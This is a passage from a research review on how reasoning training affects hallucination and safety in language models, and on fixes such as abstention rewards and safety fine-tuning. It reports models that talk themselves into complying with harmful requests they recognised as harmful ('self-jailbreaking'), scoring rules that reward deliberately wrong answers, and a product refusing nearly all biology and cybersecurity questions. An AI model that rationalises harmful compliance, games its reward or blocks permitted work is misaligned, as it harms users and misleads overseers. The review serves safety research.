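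Artificial Analysis may itself have given developers a reason to reduce guessing by including AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Under these weights, a model that gets half of the questions right and a tenth wrong would raise its expected total by answering one more question only if it is at least 56% sure of the answer. On most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, guessing would have raised the expected score at any level of confidence.

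### Invented references

AA-Omniscience has existed only since late 2025, so it can't show how hallucination changed as developers first moved from instruct to reasoning models. Queen and Zou (2026) cover more of that period in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. They called a finding "expired" if at most a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026.

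By that standard 22 of the 50 findings had expired, and another 17 had weakened. Eight persisted and three had become stronger.

One of the expired findings concerns invented references, a classic example of hallucination. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference, though some other models still invent them. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) describes the rate of invented references in the best current models as at or close to zero.

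Other kinds of hallucination have been harder to reduce. Models still invent software package names and hallucinate about niche subjects, though less than the original papers reported. This fits the argument that arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts are the hardest to get right.

The results for sycophancy, a known side effect of RLHF, are mixed. Models no longer tend to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, but they have become more likely to adjust their praise to the user's preference.

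Invented references fell sharply while reasoning training was becoming standard, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this training inevitably makes hallucination worse. The fall doesn't show that reasoning training helped, because the models also became larger and had better data and more training of other kinds, and a trend over release dates can't separate these causes.

References generated by models also still need checking. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) tested whether models could supply references for passages of biomedical text, and checked the bibliographic details as well as whether each work existed. A model that cited a real paper but got the authors or the year wrong would therefore fail, even though it would pass a test that only looked for invented works. The researchers had earlier found thousands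 of suspected fabricated references in published articles, including one article on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fake.

### Which version of the claim survives

Reasoning models do not hallucinate more as a class. The gap in hallucination rate between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, or between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, is larger than any consistent difference researchers have found between reasoning and instruct models. A buyer who knows only that a model reasons can infer very little about how often it will hallucinate.

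Two narrower claims have good support. First, small models trained to reason by distillation alone, or by reinforcement learning with no cold start, tend to become less accurate on factual questions. This evidence comes from open models of 2024 and 2025, and newer training methods may avoid the problem. Second, reasoning training tends to make models attempt questions they should decline, unless the developer prevents it. AbstentionBench supports this across many models, and Shi and colleagues' before-and-after experiment supports the claim that the reward causes it. The difference between o1 and o3 is also consistent with this, although OpenAI has not established the cause.

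The claim that reasoning training erodes the gains from RLHF is harder to support, because few of these comparisons follow one model from RLHF through reasoning training. Models distilled from a base model never had RLHF, so they had no gains from it to erode. Shi and colleagues come closest, since they started from models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But those models seldom abstained even before reasoning training, so RLHF had given them little caution that could be eroded.

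## Does reasoning training make models more willing to produce harmful output?

Reasoning training has made several open models much more willing to answer harmful requests. The evidence for this is more direct than the evidence on hallucination, because some of these models began as instruct models that refused most such requests, so researchers can test the same model before and after reasoning training.

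### Before and after reasoning training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter instruct model from Alibaba's Qwen family and three reasoning models of the same size on 1,000 harmful questions. A moderation model judged the answers. The paper also measured accuracy on GPQA, the set of hard science questions.

| Model | Harmful answers | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
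| Qwen instruct model | 16.7% | 40.4% |
| LIMO | 29.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek's R1 distillation | 50.7% | 55.6% |
| s1.1 | 60.4% | 58.6% |

s1.1 is the instruct model fine-tuned on only about 1,000 chains of thought for science problems and puzzles. The training used no outcome reward, and the data had nothing to do with safety, yet s1.1 gave harmful answers more than three times as often as the instruct model.

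Huang and colleagues found that the models with higher reasoning accuracy also gave more harmful answers, but three reasoning models are too few to establish a pattern. LIMO and s1.1 started from the same instruct model and were each trained on roughly 1,000 examples, yet LIMO's rate of harmful answers was 31 points lower, so the content of the examples probably matters a great deal.

The result for DeepSeek's model is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues treat it as derived from the instruct model, but DeepSeek distilled it from the base version. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) also note in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that the R1 distillations as a series did not start from models with safety training. A model that never learned to refuse can't lose that behavior, so only the s1.1 and LIMO results are evidence of erosion.

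The judge was also strict. One of the paper's examples of a harmful answer is s1.1 correctly naming a Spanish swear word. This strictness makes 60.4% sound more dangerous than it is, but it doesn't explain the rise, because the same judge scored the instruct model.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its relatives

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two pairs of open models with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged safe. AIR-Bench is a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The other tests concern cybersecurity, and in the phishing test the model had to hold a whole conversation with a simulated victim.

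| Test | Llama 3.3 → its R1 distillation | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 52.9% → 46.0% | 38.8% → 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% → 22.3% | 14.6% → 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% → 43.2% | 82.2% → 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Phishing | 4.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 95.0% |

Llama 3.3 already had safety training when DeepSeek distilled R1 into it, so the original and distilled models allow a proper before-and-after comparison. The distilled model was less safe on all four tests.

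DeepSeek's R1 was 13 points safer than V3 on AIR-Bench, the broadest test, but clearly less safe on two of the cybersecurity tests. DeepSeek had given R1 a late stage of reinforcement learning aimed partly at harmlessness. That stage may have covered ordinary harmful questions better than requests involving code and tools, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

Reasoning models also resisted better when the harmful purpose of a request was disguised. Such requests succeeded 82% of the time against Llama 3.3 and 75% against its distilled reasoning version, and 85% of the time against V3 and 74% against R1. Zhou and colleagues saw R1 notice the danger in some cases while working through the request. Reasoning can therefore help a model recognise harmful requests as well as comply with them.

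On every test in the table, the gap between o3-mini and R1 is larger than the gap within either pair. OpenAI has not published a version of o3-mini without reasoning training, so o3-mini's results show only that a model can reason at length and still refuse most harmful requests.

A harmful answer from a more capable model can also do more damage. When both models in a pair gave unsafe answers to the same AIR-Bench question, two reward models generally rated the reasoning model's answer as more helpful. In the phishing test, a grader scored persuasion and similar skills from 0 to 5, and V3 averaged 2.17 while R1 averaged 2.89. Both models took part in every attack, so this difference reflects skill rather than willingness.

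### Six measures and three recipes

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, carried out the broadest comparison. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgement, privacy and questions about recent news. They grouped the reasoning models by recipe: supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought, reinforcement learning with GRPO, and distillation from DeepSeek-R1. (The SFT group consists of small versions of s1.1, which also learned by imitation.)

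The paper's summary chart shows reasoning models doing worse on all six measures. But the safety result comes from the distilled models, the stereotyping result from the GRPO models and the other four from the SFT models. No single training method did that badly on all six measures. The privacy result, for example, comes from a test in which the prompt contained personal details and examples of refusing to reveal them. The SFT models leaked the details 83% of the time, the instruct models 22% and the distilled models only 5%.

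The toxicity results depend on which instruct models are used as the baseline. Models continued about 1,200 snippets of toxic web text, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations. Kini and colleagues report an average score of 17.7% for the instruct models, against 41.9% after SFT and 31.4% after GRPO. But the 17.7% is an average over five instruct models, only some of which correspond to the reasoning models in each group, and the comparison changes when only the corresponding models are averaged.

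| Recipe | Matching instruct models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.0% | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 9.7% | 31.4% |
| Distillation | 20.0% | 20.3% |

With these baselines, the increase after SFT is smaller than reported and the increase after GRPO is larger. Distillation made no difference on average, because toxicity rose in two of the four models and fell in the other two.

Reinforcement learning probably doesn't account for all of the GRPO increase. DeepScaleR, the smallest model in that group, is a DeepSeek distillation that its developers trained further with reinforcement learning, which raised its toxicity score only from 23.3% to 23.6%. The other two are Qwen3 models, and they are compared with a sibling instruct model rather than the model they started from, so their increases may partly reflect other differences in training.

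DeepScaleR also accounts for the GRPO group's higher rate of agreement with stereotypes. With a neutral prompt, the group agreed with stereotyped statements 14.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the instruct models. DeepScaleR's rate was 43%, while the other two models in the group had rates of 0% and 0.2%. The distilled model DeepScaleR was trained from already had a rate of 39%.

### Are the SFT models misaligned or broken?

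In the ethics test, models read a short description of someone's behaviour and replied "wrong" or "not wrong". The instruct models almost never refused, but the SFT models refused 83% of these harmless questions. When the SFT models answered, they were right 26% of the time, well below chance.

The smallest SFT model refused every question when the prompt contained no examples, but refused none when it contained five. Five examples are unlikely to have removed a real moral objection, so many of the recorded refusals were probably failures to produce a usable answer. The two larger models kept refusing even with examples, so this can't explain every refusal. On news questions from 2023, none of the three models' answers exactly matched the answer key, although 6% to 10% of their outputs contained the right answer.

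The toxicity scores also suggest that these models had become worse at following instructions. The table shows the scores for the 7-billion-parameter pair under three kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | Instruct model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic content | 27.6% | 40.5% |
| Neutral | 32.6% | 41.2% |
| Be offensive | 57.4% | 47.2% |

After SFT, the model was more toxic when told to be polite and less toxic when told to be offensive. If SFT had simply made the model more willing to do harm, it should have scored higher in all three rows.

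This problem does not explain Huang and colleagues' results. Their version of s1.1 was much larger and answered hard science questions well, but it still answered most harmful requests.

The instruct models handled 80% of harmful prompts safely, compared with 20% for the distilled models. The baseline is again a problem, because DeepSeek made these four distilled models from base models, which had no safety training to lose. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much reasoning training reduces safety, but it does show that a company shouldn't use such a model in place of an instruct model without further work.

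Kini and colleagues suggest that the general cause is drift, which they measure as the KL divergence between a reasoning model and its instruct baseline. On the ethics questions, the divergence was 410 for the smallest SFT model, 27 for the distilled model and 19 for DeepScaleR. The SFT model had also changed the most in its answers. But KL divergence adds up over every token, including the chain of thought *z* that comes before the answer *y*:

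KL(total) = KL(*z*) + average KL(*y* given *z*)

A reasoning chain of 800 tokens with an average divergence of 0.5 per token adds 400 to the total, even if the model then gives the same answer it would have given before. A large total is therefore a reason to test a model's safety, but it can't show that safety has declined. Kini and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic, not causal.

### Has refusal gone, or is it inactive?

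The simplest explanation for the loss of refusal is that further training overwrites the refusal behavior, as ordinary fine-tuning can. Reasoning data may do this especially easily because safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response, which in a reasoning model are part of the chain of thought. Zhou and colleagues observed that models without reasoning training usually refuse at once, while in R1 the chain of thought usually determines whether the answer is safe. This would help explain how 1,000 examples could undo so much safety training.

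Reasoning models can still recognize harmful requests, however. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven reasoning models and six instruct models could identify them. Both groups did so almost perfectly, but only the reasoning models often went on to comply. The paper attributes this to the structure of the chains of thought that models learn from, which go straight from understanding a problem to solving it. A chain of thought about algebra, for example, doesn't need a step for deciding whether to solve the problem.

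Li and colleagues argue that reasoning training hides a model's safety mechanisms without removing them. They tested R1 distillations with 7 and 8 billion parameters and found that the models could still refuse when the prompt included examples of refusal. Adding these examples cut harmful answers on one test from 29% to 1% in both models, and roughly halved them on a harder test.

Li and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that reasoning depends on. They scored each connection by multiplying the size of its weight by the strength of its input, and removed those that ranked in the top 40% on reasoning problems but not in the top 30% on a set of safe responses. Both models then gave far fewer harmful answers, whereas removing a random 20% of connections had little effect. They conclude that overactive reasoning had been masking the safety mechanisms.

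The selection rule favours this conclusion because it protected connections that were important for safe responses. The random removal did not, so the comparison is not fully fair. A model that has lost its ability to reason might also give fewer harmful answers because it can no longer work out useful ones. DeepSeek distilled both models from base models, so the mechanisms Li and colleagues found are unlikely to be left over from RLHF. They more likely come from pretraining or from refusals in the text the models imitated. The experiment is good evidence that a reasoning model can have an inactive capacity to refuse, but it does not show that earlier RLHF survives reasoning training.

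### Reasoning towards compliance

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes reasoning models that recognise a request as harmful and then argue themselves into helping. In one case, a model asked to plan the theft of customers' card details reasoned that the user might be a security professional, although nothing in the request suggested it. The model's training data covered only science problems and puzzles, and the researchers found none of the phrases typical of such arguments in it.

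The study tested models on 313 harmful prompts. The starting models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. Arguments of this kind appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the unsafe cases, depending on the model. In more than 85% of the cases with such an argument, the chain of thought had also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

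These rates may be somewhat high. The threshold for counting an answer as unsafe was only 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). The researchers also fixed the length of the reasoning at 500 tokens. R1 sometimes identifies a problem only near the end of its chain of thought, so some of these models might have refused if they had reasoned for longer.

Yong and Bach found the behaviour in models trained by imitation, by reinforcement learning and by both. But the evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker than it appears. Nvidia's Nemotron, one of the models they list as trained only by reinforcement learning, started from a DeepSeek distillation and may have inherited the behaviour from it.

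The researchers tested whether the arguments affect the outcome by pausing a model at each sentence that excused the request and having it write a different one. They measured the model's activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. The original sentences raised compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed each by 0.2 or less. The model refused more often when the researchers pushed its activations back towards perceiving harm.

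The arguments therefore contribute to unsafe answers, but they can't be the main cause in every model, since many unsafe answers contained no such argument. In the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, activations at the last token of the prompt also leaned towards compliance, before the model had written any reasoning. In the instruct model it came from, they leaned strongly towards refusal. After the researchers retrained s1.1 with some safety examples, about 37% of its safe responses still contained an argument for helping, but the model refused anyway.

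These results suggest that reasoning training first makes a model more willing to comply with any request, and that the chain of thought then gives it more chances to find reasons not to refuse. This fits the findings that the models can still recognise harm and that a reminder can easily restore refusal. But most of the detailed evidence comes from small models trained by imitation, and training on outcome rewards may work differently.

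### Harmful content in the chain of thought

A model can refuse in its final answer after writing something harmful in its chain of thought. Zhou and colleagues judged the chain of thought and the final answer separately, using the same criteria.

| Test | R1's final answers | R1's chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 51.6% safe | 48.5% safe |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4% safe | 4.8% safe |
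| Misuse of a code interpreter | 49.6% safe | 38.9% safe |
| Disguised harmful requests | 33.2% safe | 18.9% safe |

The distilled Llama model showed the same pattern on all four tests. In the more serious cases, it worked through ways of carrying out the request before refusing. In other cases, it spotted the problem early and looked for a harmless alternative, but mentioned some relevant information while doing so.

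The practical risk depends on who can read the chain of thought. Anyone who runs an open model can read all of it, so a refusal at the end offers little protection. A company can keep harmful content in the chain from reaching users by hiding it, but unsafe reasoning can still affect the answer. Hu and colleagues cite studies that found unsafe reasoning to be the main cause of unsafe answers.

### Developers that train for safety

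Most of the models in these comparisons are research projects or open releases whose developers concentrated on reasoning. Kini and colleagues found no safety results in the release reports for s1.1, DeepScaleR or Qwen3. Yong and Bach restored refusal in s1.1 with as few as 50 safety examples, which suggests the main problem was neglect. The results show what happens when a developer adds reasoning and does little to maintain refusal. They are much weaker evidence about models such as o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies.

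Recent Claude models also reason before answering. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model's results on standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5. Both models reason, so the mixed results aren't evidence that reasoning training erodes safety. The same limitation applies to any system card that compares a Claude, GPT or Gemini model only with an earlier reasoning model.

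Safeguards outside the model make the comparison even harder, because a user who gets a safe response can't tell whether the model would have refused without them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, explains that the two are the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. When Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

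Outside testers said Fable 5 was too cautious. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that it refused about 35% of the tasks, including science questions that the system had wrongly flagged as dangerous. By Fable 5.1, Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards to block fewer harmless requests, though they were still more likely to be triggered than those on Claude Opus 5.

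These reports show that a product built on a reasoning model can refuse too much, but not whether reasoning training weakened the model's own refusals. The best evidence that a safety-minded developer can avoid serious erosion is still from 2025, when o3-mini behaved safely in 70% to 95% of cases on tests where R1 did so in 0% to 52%. Those figures don't rule out a smaller loss, because they don't show how often o3-mini would have refused before reasoning training.

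## What restores truthfulness and safety in reasoning models, and at what cost?

The outcome reward gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, and the chains of thought used to train reasoning models rarely include a step for declining a harmful request. Researchers have fixed both problems in open models, often with little training. Most of the fixes lead to fewer correct answers, weaker reasoning or more computation.

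### Scoring errors below abstentions

The simplest way to restore truthfulness is to score a wrong answer below "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In the earlier group of eight answers, with one right, five wrong and two abstentions, this reward raises the advantage of each abstention from −0.38 to +0.71, so training makes abstentions more likely.

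If a group had five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the mean reward would be +0.5 and each abstention would have an advantage of −0.71. An abstention has a positive advantage only when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which amounts to a threshold of 50% accuracy among the attempted answers.

The paper treats every group with an abstention and at least one right answer as discouraging abstention, and reports that abstention fell in such groups during training. The group with one right answer and five wrong ones is an exception, so most groups in the experiment presumably had more right answers than wrong ones.

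The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on that set and three others, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the averages. "Ordinary reinforcement learning" means the same algorithm with a reward of −1 for both abstentions and errors. This is equivalent to the outcome reward after GRPO normalises the scores.

| Method | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory |
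|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting instruct model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 20.7% | 57.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.2% | 47.7% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

When models were given documents, TruthRL produced 28.9 percentage points fewer wrong answers than ordinary reinforcement learning, a relative cut of about 61%. It also produced 7.8 points fewer right answers. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the benefit of a right one. The loss of right answers was larger on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, where they fell from 26.1% to 15.0%.

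Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing *a*, the reward for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. The researchers tried three values of *a* on the training set.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
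| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each right answer lost, but moving from 0 to +0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones.

The model trained with TruthRL was also suitably cautious on school mathematics, which was not part of its training. It abstained on 2.7% of the problems and solved slightly more than the starting model did. A model trained with R-Tuning, the supervised method for teaching abstention, abstained on 91% of the same problems.

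### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide how much to rely on the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

*R* = *a* − (*s* − *a*)²

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

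If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, the expected reward is

*q*[1 − (1 − *s*)²] − (1 − *q*)*s*² = *q*² − (*s* − *q*)²

The last term is never negative and is zero only when *s* equals *q*, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the answer's chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.20. When *s* equals *q*, the average reward is *q*², which grows with *q*, so the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

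Not every scoring rule has this second property. With the logarithmic score, the reward is the correctness score plus the log of the probability the model gave to what happened. An answer given with an honest 50% confidence then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model can earn a higher reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* uses the logarithmic score to train confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone, with either score, can encourage this kind of cheating.

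They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. The table compares their reward with the ordinary outcome reward.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
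|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Outcome reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Accuracy fell by less than a point. The model used much more computation, writing an average of 249 tokens per question instead of 92, many of them to analyze its own uncertainty. When it was told to skip this analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens and the calibration error rose to 0.09, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration.

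Calibration transferred only partly to other subjects, where the error of 0.21 was half the base model's but still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. It also still gave wrong answers, and a low confidence score helps only a user who acts on it.

Wang and colleagues' method, CAPO, repairs the model's ranking of right answers above wrong ones without asking it to state its confidence. CAPO gives the most weight to pairs where the wrong answer has the higher probability, whereas ordinary GRPO weights every pair of right and wrong answers equally. It also ignores right answers that are very unlikely under the base model, since these are often lucky guesses. They report up to 15% better calibration for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy at least comparable to GRPO's.

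### Checking the reasoning

The outcome reward can reinforce a false statement in the chain of thought if the final answer happens to be right. Li and Ng try to prevent this with a method called FSPO, which checks each sentence of the reasoning against passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The total reward for an answer is

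*R* = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + average sentence score

FSPO then adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. If an answer has an advantage of −0.38 but contains a sentence that the passages support, the tokens in that sentence get +0.38 instead. If the passages contradict a sentence in a successful answer, FSPO reverses that sentence's advantage too. The model can therefore learn from sound steps in a wrong answer, and training doesn't reinforce errors that left the final answer correct.

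FSPO training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38% to 58%. The model's score on HaluEval, the two-choice test, rose from 48%, about what guessing would give, to 83%. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 36% to 76%. FSPO beat ordinary GRPO on both HaluEval and MATH-500.

These results came from training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. With 8,000 factual questions, accuracy on MATH-500 fell, and Li and Ng suspect that the extra factual data interfered with mathematics. The trained model was also far weaker at mathematics than the reasoning models whose hallucinations prompted the work. It solved 17% of the problems from a 2024 competition, compared with 56% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. These results therefore don't show whether a much stronger reasoner could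 keep its ability under the same reward.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a cruder reward, 1 if nothing in the retrieved evidence contradicts the answer and 0 otherwise, and aims to preserve the model's other abilities. This might work because, in the exact solution of the RLHF objective, training multiplies the probability of every answer with a reward of 1 by the same factor, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. A reward that also scored detail or style would change those relative probabilities.

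### Reflection before answering

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines abstention with a check on the model's own reasoning. The model drafts an answer, writes a short reflection on whether the draft is reliable, then gives a final answer or says "I don't know". The reflection earns +1 if its verdict on the draft is correct and −1 if it isn't.

REIN scores abstention by comparing 16 attempts at the same question. Each "I don't know" gains a point if none of the attempts is right and loses a point if at least one is.

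This rule favours abstention much less than TruthRL's does. In the example with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, REIN would penalise the abstentions because the model succeeded once. That makes sense if the aim is to stop the model abstaining on problems it can solve. But for a user who receives a single answer, a one-in-six chance of success is a poor reason for the model to attempt the question.

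Training used only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and testing used four sets. With REIN, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered an average of 90.5% of the questions. On the harder problems in MATH-500, Qwen answered 83.5% and Llama answered 81.5%.

The paper's most prominent figure is a 58% to 72% reduction in a "hallucination proxy", the share of wrong drafts that the model rates as reliable in its reflection. The proxy therefore measures self-assessment, not the number of wrong answers. For Qwen on GSM8K, the number of wrong final answers can be calculated from the other published figures.

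| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the new rewards | 84.6% | 15.2% | 0.2% |
| With the reflection reward | 85.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| With the abstention reward | 84.3% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| With both | 85.0% | 8.8% | 6.2% |

Wrong answers fell by about 40% with no loss of correct ones, and nearly all of that reduction came from the abstention reward. Reflection improved the model's judgments of its drafts much more than it improved its answers. Increasing reflection from one round to three lowered correct answers from 85.0% to 77.9%, because the model became too critical of its own work.

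The model mostly abstained on questions it could not answer. For about 80% of the questions where it said "I don't know", it also failed to find the right answer in 64 further attempts. However, it still gave an answer to roughly three in ten of the questions it failed in all 64 attempts.

### Long answers

A model's biography of someone can mix facts the model is sure of with guesses, and a single confidence score for the whole text doesn't show which are which. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a model to list its claims with a confidence score for each, then write its answer from the claims that score above a threshold.

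They found that a single reward for both accuracy and calibration worked badly, because as the model became more accurate it learned to give high confidence to everything. They therefore trained calibration first and accuracy second. The calibration stage uses DPO on pairs of outputs that make the same claims with different confidence figures. In the accuracy stage, a correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. This stage excludes the tokens that express confidence from training, so that it doesn't undo the calibration.

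On biographies, the share of accurate claims rose from 46% to 66%. A rival reinforcement learning method reached 47%, and the paper's headline improvement of 39.9% is relative to that result. Most of the gain appeared after the calibration stage, presumably because the model could then drop doubtful claims. Calibration worsened on this test, with the error rising from 0.124 to 0.189, but improved on a broader test of factual answers.

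### Reasoning over written rules

Developers can make reasoning models safer by training them to apply safety rules in the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues introduced OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, in 2024. The model first answers risky prompts with the relevant policy included. Developers select the answers whose reasoning applies the policy well, remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the result, so that it learns to recall the rules without being given them. They then train it with reinforcement learning, using a judge model that has access to the policy.

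In ordinary RLHF, a model must infer the rules from many scored examples. Here it learns the text of the rules and practises using it, which should help with requests that no example covered. The model also decides whether to refuse by reasoning, so the decision depends less on the first few words of the response.

Other researchers have adapted the approach to open models. STAR-1, described by In and colleagues, is a carefully selected set of safety examples built on the same idea. However, Yong and Bach cite studies in which sophisticated attacks still worked on reasoning models that had learned to reason about safety.

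### Repairs with small datasets

Yong and Bach restored refusal in the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 with 50 safety examples, only about 5% of its training data. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests on safety tests, and they report that it kept its reasoning performance. A model trained on millions of chains of thought might need many more safety examples.

In and colleagues argue that the order of steps in the reasoning matters more than the amount of data. Telling a model to first consider whether a request was harmful did not work reliably. In one case, a user asked a small s1 model for a sexist email about a colleague. The model reasoned that writing it would be unethical, and then wrote it because the user had asked.

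Their method, AltTrain, fine-tunes a finished reasoning model on 1,000 examples, about 900 harmful and 100 harmless. Each chain of thought has three parts:

- one sentence that restates the request, taken from DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning;
- one sentence from GPT-4o that judges whether the request is harmful and gives a reason;
- for a harmful request, a statement that no further thought is needed, or for a harmless one, the rest of R1's reasoning.

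Training an 8-billion-parameter model took about an hour on one GPU. According to In and colleagues, the training made responses much safer and had little effect on mathematics, coding, question answering and summarising. Reasoning ability fell noticeably without the opening sentence, probably because these models had learned always to begin by restating the problem.

Li and colleagues argue that reasoning training hides a model's safety mechanisms without removing them. They developed a repair called SafeReAct to reactivate those mechanisms, and it brought harmful answers close to zero in their tests. All three repairs fit the evidence that reasoning models can still recognise harm and mainly need to act on it.

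### The safety tax

*Safety Tax* (Huang et al.), which measured the rise in harmful answers, also found that reversing it could badly damage reasoning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1 on 1,000 harmful requests in two ways, using either answers with a short, fixed chain of thought and an immediate refusal, or answers with long chains of thought from a dataset called SafeChain. Reasoning accuracy in the table is the average of two mathematics tests and GPQA.

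| Model, 32 billion parameters | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1 | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1 after direct refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Training on direct refusals made the model very safe but lowered its accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than the instruct model it came from. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but harmful answers were still almost twice as common as in the instruct model.

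The often-quoted accuracy drop of about 15 points comes from the two other reasoning models in the study. After training on direct refusals, accuracy on GPQA fell by 15.2 points in DeepSeek's distilled model and by 14.6 in LIMO. Training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO's accuracy fell by 8 points with SafeChain, and the model became no safer.

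Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But they tested a severe version of that order, in which the model trained on the safety examples five times with no reasoning problems mixed in. Each direct-refusal example also taught it to stop thinking almost immediately, so it is not surprising that the model then did badly on problems that need long thought.

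Later repairs avoid some of these conditions. Yong and Bach mixed their safety examples with the reasoning data. In and colleagues also did safety training after reasoning training, but their harmless examples kept R1's full reasoning, which may be why the model still reasoned at length when it needed to. *FalseReject* (2025) reports a similar result from training on a mixture of general and safety chains of thought. These models were safer than models without reasoning training, kept their general abilities and almost never refused harmless requests.

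A loss of 15 points therefore seems to result from how Huang and colleagues trained their models, and careful developers can probably avoid most of it. A loss of a point or two is harder to rule out, because the studies use different models and safety tests, and one problem in a 30-problem competition changes the score by more than 3 points.

### Where the repairs fall short

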